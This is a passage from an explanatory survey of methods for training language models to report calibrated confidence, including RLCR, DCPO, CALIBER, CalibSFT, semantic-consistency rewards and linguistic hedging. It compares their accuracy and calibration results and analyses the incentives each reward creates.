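In the main experiment, the researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but in two thirds of cases they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it, so low confidence was often appropriate.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Six other tests, accuracy | Six other tests, calibration error |
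|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The base model's stated confidence is poorly calibrated here. This doesn't contradict the finding that base models are usually calibrated when researchers measure how often sampled answers agree.

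The classifier in the third row is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first one is right. RLCR, which uses only one model, did slightly better. In a similar experiment on mathematics, both methods reached a calibration error of 0.10, but the classifier was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they had the RLVR model write one, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

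The stated confidence also helped in choosing among several answers. Weighting each answer's vote by its confidence gave higher average accuracy across seven tests than a plain majority vote.

### When accuracy and calibration pull apart

RLCR applies one combined reward to everything the model writes. Ma and colleagues argue that this makes accuracy and calibration conflict during training. Suppose a model is overconfident but still tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. An update that makes right answers more frequent also raises average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. This is compatible with the proof for RLCR, which concerns the best possible model at the end of training, not the steps leading to it.

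The DCPO method applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward only to the confidence tokens. On five mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.8 percent accuracy with DCPO and 56.5 percent with RLCR. Calibration errors were similar, at 0.128 with DCPO and 0.139 with RLCR.

DCPO's calibration reward also has a weakness, because it uses the absolute gap between the stated confidence and its target instead of the squared gap. The target is a weighted average of the share of the group's attempts that were right and the attempt's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. With equal weights and a 60 percent success rate, right attempts have a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. A model that can't tell right attempts from wrong ones minimises the average absolute gap by always stating 0.8, the more common target. To minimise the average squared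 gap, it would state 0.6, the true success rate.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can estimate how often it solves a given problem before it starts reasoning, but it can judge a particular answer only after reaching it. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. If five of eight attempts at a problem succeed, the target for the confidence stated before reasoning is 0.625 in all eight attempts. The target for the confidence stated afterwards is 1 in the five successful attempts and 0 in the other three.

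On mathematics problems, this gave a 7-billion-parameter model a calibration error of 0.028, about half the 0.059 of the best method that asked only once. The model revised its estimate in the right direction, but only slightly. On subjects outside its training, its confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points after a right answer and fell by 3.6 after a wrong one.

Swapping the two targets slightly lowered this model's error on mathematics, to 0.024, but raised it on other subjects. On TriviaQA, for example, the error rose from 0.082 to 0.128.

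The same experiments show why calibration error isn't enough. A method that asked for confidence only before the reasoning had a calibration error of 0.023 on a 30-billion-parameter model, almost the lowest of all. But its AUROC was 0.508, so its confidence scores were nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) also ask for two numbers, but the second is the model's confidence that its reasoning as a whole is sound. RL-ARC subtracts a penalty from the RLCR reward. The penalty grows with the squared gap between the two numbers when the answer is right, and with the square of the confidence in the reasoning when it is wrong. On tests outside the training subject, this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error from 0.20 with RLCR to 0.16.

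These penalties make understatement pay. If both have a weight of 1 and the model can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones, the best confidence to state in the answer is

q = p / (1 + p(1 − p))

which is 0.48 when the true probability is 0.6. That bias is helpful where a model would otherwise be overconfident, as it usually is on unfamiliar subjects. It may account for much of the gain, since the AUROC on those tests was 0.54 with either method. The model had become more cautious without getting better at recognising its mistakes.

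### Numbers that a model rarely states

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three open models before any calibration training. Fewer than 5 percent of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the values clustered around a few high numbers whether the answer was right or wrong.

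The bunching persists because training pushes each option in proportion to its probability, as in entropy collapse. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem, and it states a confidence of 0.95 in 99 percent of its attempts and 0.3 in the rest. Stating 0.3 has the better expected score, but training pushes the model towards it about 25 times more weakly than if the model stated each number half the time. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not improve. The model had shifted between a few common confidence values without learning which of its answers were less likely to be correct.

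Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model makes 50 attempts at each question, and the researchers replace the confidence stated in each attempt with the average of the question's success rate and the attempt's own score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). They then select equal numbers of examples for every confidence level, because 61 percent of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns to state its confidence from all the examples but learns reasoning only from the correct ones, so it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes.

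Starting RLCR from this model lowered its calibration error on general reasoning tests from 0.31 to 0.18. CalibSFT alone reduced the error to 0.25 but made the model worse at ranking its answers on those tests, so the reinforcement learning was still needed.

Damani's RLCR model stated a much wider range of confidence levels from the start of testing. The training questions with missing paragraphs probably helped, because they gave the model many cases where stating low confidence earned a higher reward.

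### Changing the answers instead of the report

All of these methods train the model to write its confidence as a number. Yu and colleagues object that such numbers are unstable. A Llama model trained with RLCR could state quite different confidences in responses that gave the same answer. Damani and colleagues found less variation, but they held the whole solution fixed and had the model regenerate only the analysis and the confidence.

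Yu's method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), asks for no number at all. It trains the model so that its right answers agree with one another and its wrong answers don't. Suppose eight attempts at the capital of Australia give Canberra four times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once:

| Answer | Share of other attempts that agree | Reward for correctness | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
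| Canberra | 3/7 | 1 | 0.43 | 1.43 |
| Sydney | 2/7 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An answer's extra reward is the share of sampled answers that agree with it if it is right, and one minus that share if it is wrong. Training therefore favours the correct answer, Canberra, over both errors, and discourages the repeated error more than the isolated one. After training, the spread of sampled answers better indicates how likely the model is to be right.

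On HotpotQA, the Llama model's calibration error was 0.098 with CSR and 0.257 with RLVR. With four other measures of the spread, CSR was better than both RLVR and the starting model in 23 of 24 comparisons. A user still has to sample several answers to get a confidence estimate, and the researchers sampled 16 per question.

This reward can also go wrong. When Yu and colleagues removed the part for correctness, accuracy fell to about 3 percent. Even the full reward has a flaw late in training, when the weight on the extra part rises to 1.2. If an answer appears only once in a group, it then earns more for being wrong (1.2) than for being right (1). This may be one reason CSR raised Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA to only 27 percent, compared with 31 percent for RLVR.

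### Targets taken from entropy

The spread of sampled answers can also serve as the target for a stated number, so that the finished model needs only one run. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, sample several answers to each training question and turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. From the similarities between the vectors they compute the von Neumann entropy:

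H = −Σ λ ln λ

Here the λ are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, scaled to add up to one. If the answers fall into groups with nothing in common, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the answers, and the result is the same as semantic entropy. Unlike semantic entropy, this measure also accounts for answers whose meanings are only partly similar.

The researchers use Platt scaling to convert the entropy H into a probability that the answer is wrong, fitting the curve σ(A × H + B) to data showing which answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for stating an uncertainty close to that probability. This target can take any value between 0 and 1 and is the same for every attempt at a question, whereas a right-or-wrong label can change between attempts.

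With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on factual questions, the entropy targets gave a calibration error of 7.2 percent, compared with 15.7 percent for training on the Brier score. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, which the model had not trained on, the error was 3.2 percent with the entropy targets and 33.3 percent with the Brier score. The AUROC on GSM8K was about 67 percent with both, so the entropy targets improved the overall level of confidence but not how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. The training couldn't reduce accuracy, because the original model produced the answers and the training changed only the added weights that produce the confidence.

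Like semantic entropy, these targets miss errors that a model repeats in every sample. The training therefore teaches a model to report how consistent its answers are. Yax and colleagues found that models also rely on this consistency in unfamiliar subjects.

### From numbers to words

People rarely state probabilities in conversation, so a chatbot may need to express its confidence in words. The simplest approach is to keep the same reward and limit the model to a few labels. When Wang and colleagues trained with "low", "medium" and "high" after CalibSFT, the calibration error on general reasoning tests was 0.20, compared with 0.18 for two-decimal probabilities. The labels were also a little worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

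Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable, so that a program could look up the missing fact before the model answered. The rewards were:

| Answer | Without the marker | With the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0 |

Writing the uncertainty marker gives a higher expected reward when 3.5p is greater than 5p − 2(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. This is true when p is below 57 percent. After training, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38 to 59 percent across six sets of factual questions. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7 to 28.5 percent, but much of that gain may come from the model finishing more of its responses, because the share that ended with a proper answer line rose from 59 to nearly 100 percent.

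Ordinary hedges such as "probably" are harder to calibrate because readers disagree about what they mean. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents the confidence a sentence conveys as a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), and readers agree more closely when α + β is larger. With α = 7 and β = 3, readers take the sentence to mean about 70 percent on average, but their interpretations vary a good deal. With α = 70 and β = 30, the average is the same, but nearly all readers agree.

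Yeh's method edits a model's answers without changing the model. It estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects the mean confidence with Platt scaling, and looks up hedges that convey roughly the corrected confidence. A language model then rewrites the answer with those hedges. This reduced calibration error by up to 58 percent on the kinds of question used to fit the correction. Language models rated the hedges, so the result depends on how closely their ratings match those of human readers.

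The researchers also propose a measure, which they call faithfulness, that penalises a misleading sentence more when readers agree on how confident it sounds. A group of wrong answers that sounded confident to nearly all readers scored 2.93, and a group that sounded somewhat less confident and divided readers scored 0.49 (lower is better). Despite its name, the measure compares the wording with the truth, not with the model's internal confidence.

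### The cost in accuracy

Several teams have trained models with both RLVR and RLCR, and they disagree about how much accuracy the calibration reward costs:

| Study | Model and test | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, RLVR | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9 | 72.7 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2 | 65.3 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
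| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 32.8 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Distilled Llama 8B, mathematics | 59.5 | 52.1 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Finlay and colleagues | 30B model, GPQA | 59.9 | 42.8 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The difficulty of the problems may explain part of this. Once a model's confidence is accurate, its expected reward under RLCR is p², where p is its chance of success. Raising that chance from 10 to 20 percent adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent adds 0.17. Under ordinary RLVR, either improvement adds 0.1. RLCR therefore rewards improvement less than RLVR does on hard problems and more on easy ones.

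Ma's results fit this pattern. When both models had to state a confidence, RLCR was less accurate than RLVR on both AIME tests but slightly more accurate on three easier tests. However, each AIME test has only 30 problems, so a seven-point difference is about two problems.

The large loss on GPQA came after training on mathematics alone, and CALIBER, which also uses a single combined reward, scored 58.0 percent on GPQA. A calibration reward therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy much. Some losses are also superficial. One of Damani's models, which had supervised fine-tuning before RLCR on mathematics, scored only 43.8 percent on other subjects. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one instruction not to do this raised the score to 49.8 percent.

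### What carries over to new subjects

Calibration training usually helps on subjects that the model didn't train on, but much less than on the training subject. A model trained with RLCR had a calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA, its training dataset, and 0.21 on the other tests. On those tests, it also gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, so its confidences could add up to more than 1.

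SimpleQA's obscure facts are the hardest case. Finlay's 7-billion-parameter model answered only about 5 percent of those questions correctly, whichever training method was used. Its calibration error was 0.79 with RLVR, 0.55 with RLCR and 0.30 with CALIBER. RLCR and CALIBER lowered the model's stated confidence, but it was still far too high.

Good calibration on a new test can also be a coincidence. Damani's RLVR model gave confidence levels between 85 and 100 percent on almost every question. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, because it happened to answer about 90 percent of those questions correctly.

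### A better report or better knowledge?

Training could improve stated confidence by giving the model new information about its own reliability, or by helping it use information it already has. Guo and colleagues found evidence that it helps the model use existing information. Besides the marker, they trained a model to state its confidence as a number q, with a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is mathematically the same as RLCR's reward. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 34.5 to 35.8 percent, while the calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of wrong answers stated with more than 70 percent confidence fell from 89 to 4 percent.

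After training, the model's activations remained similar to the original model's throughout the network. The last layers had originally produced high numbers for both right and wrong answers, but now produced low numbers for many of the wrong ones. The training seems mainly to have changed how the model turned an existing signal into digits. Training with the marker, by contrast, changed the late layers considerably.

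This would explain why calibration can improve so much without a change in accuracy. It would also limit the improvement, since the stated number can't be more informative than the signal behind it. CSR goes further by changing which answers the model gives, although it still relies on the correct answers used in training to determine which of the model's answers to spread out.

### Use by the large laboratories

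Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, developed CALIBER and tested it on two of the company's own models. A commercial developer has tried such rewards, then, but its experiments don't show that any released product was trained with them. The largest model in these studies had about 30 billion parameters.

The strongest models of late 2026 differ widely in how often they decline to answer questions they would get wrong, as the scores of Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience show. A calibration reward could explain the difference, but so could training on unanswerable questions or a penalty for wrong answers, and the scores aren't enough to identify the cause.
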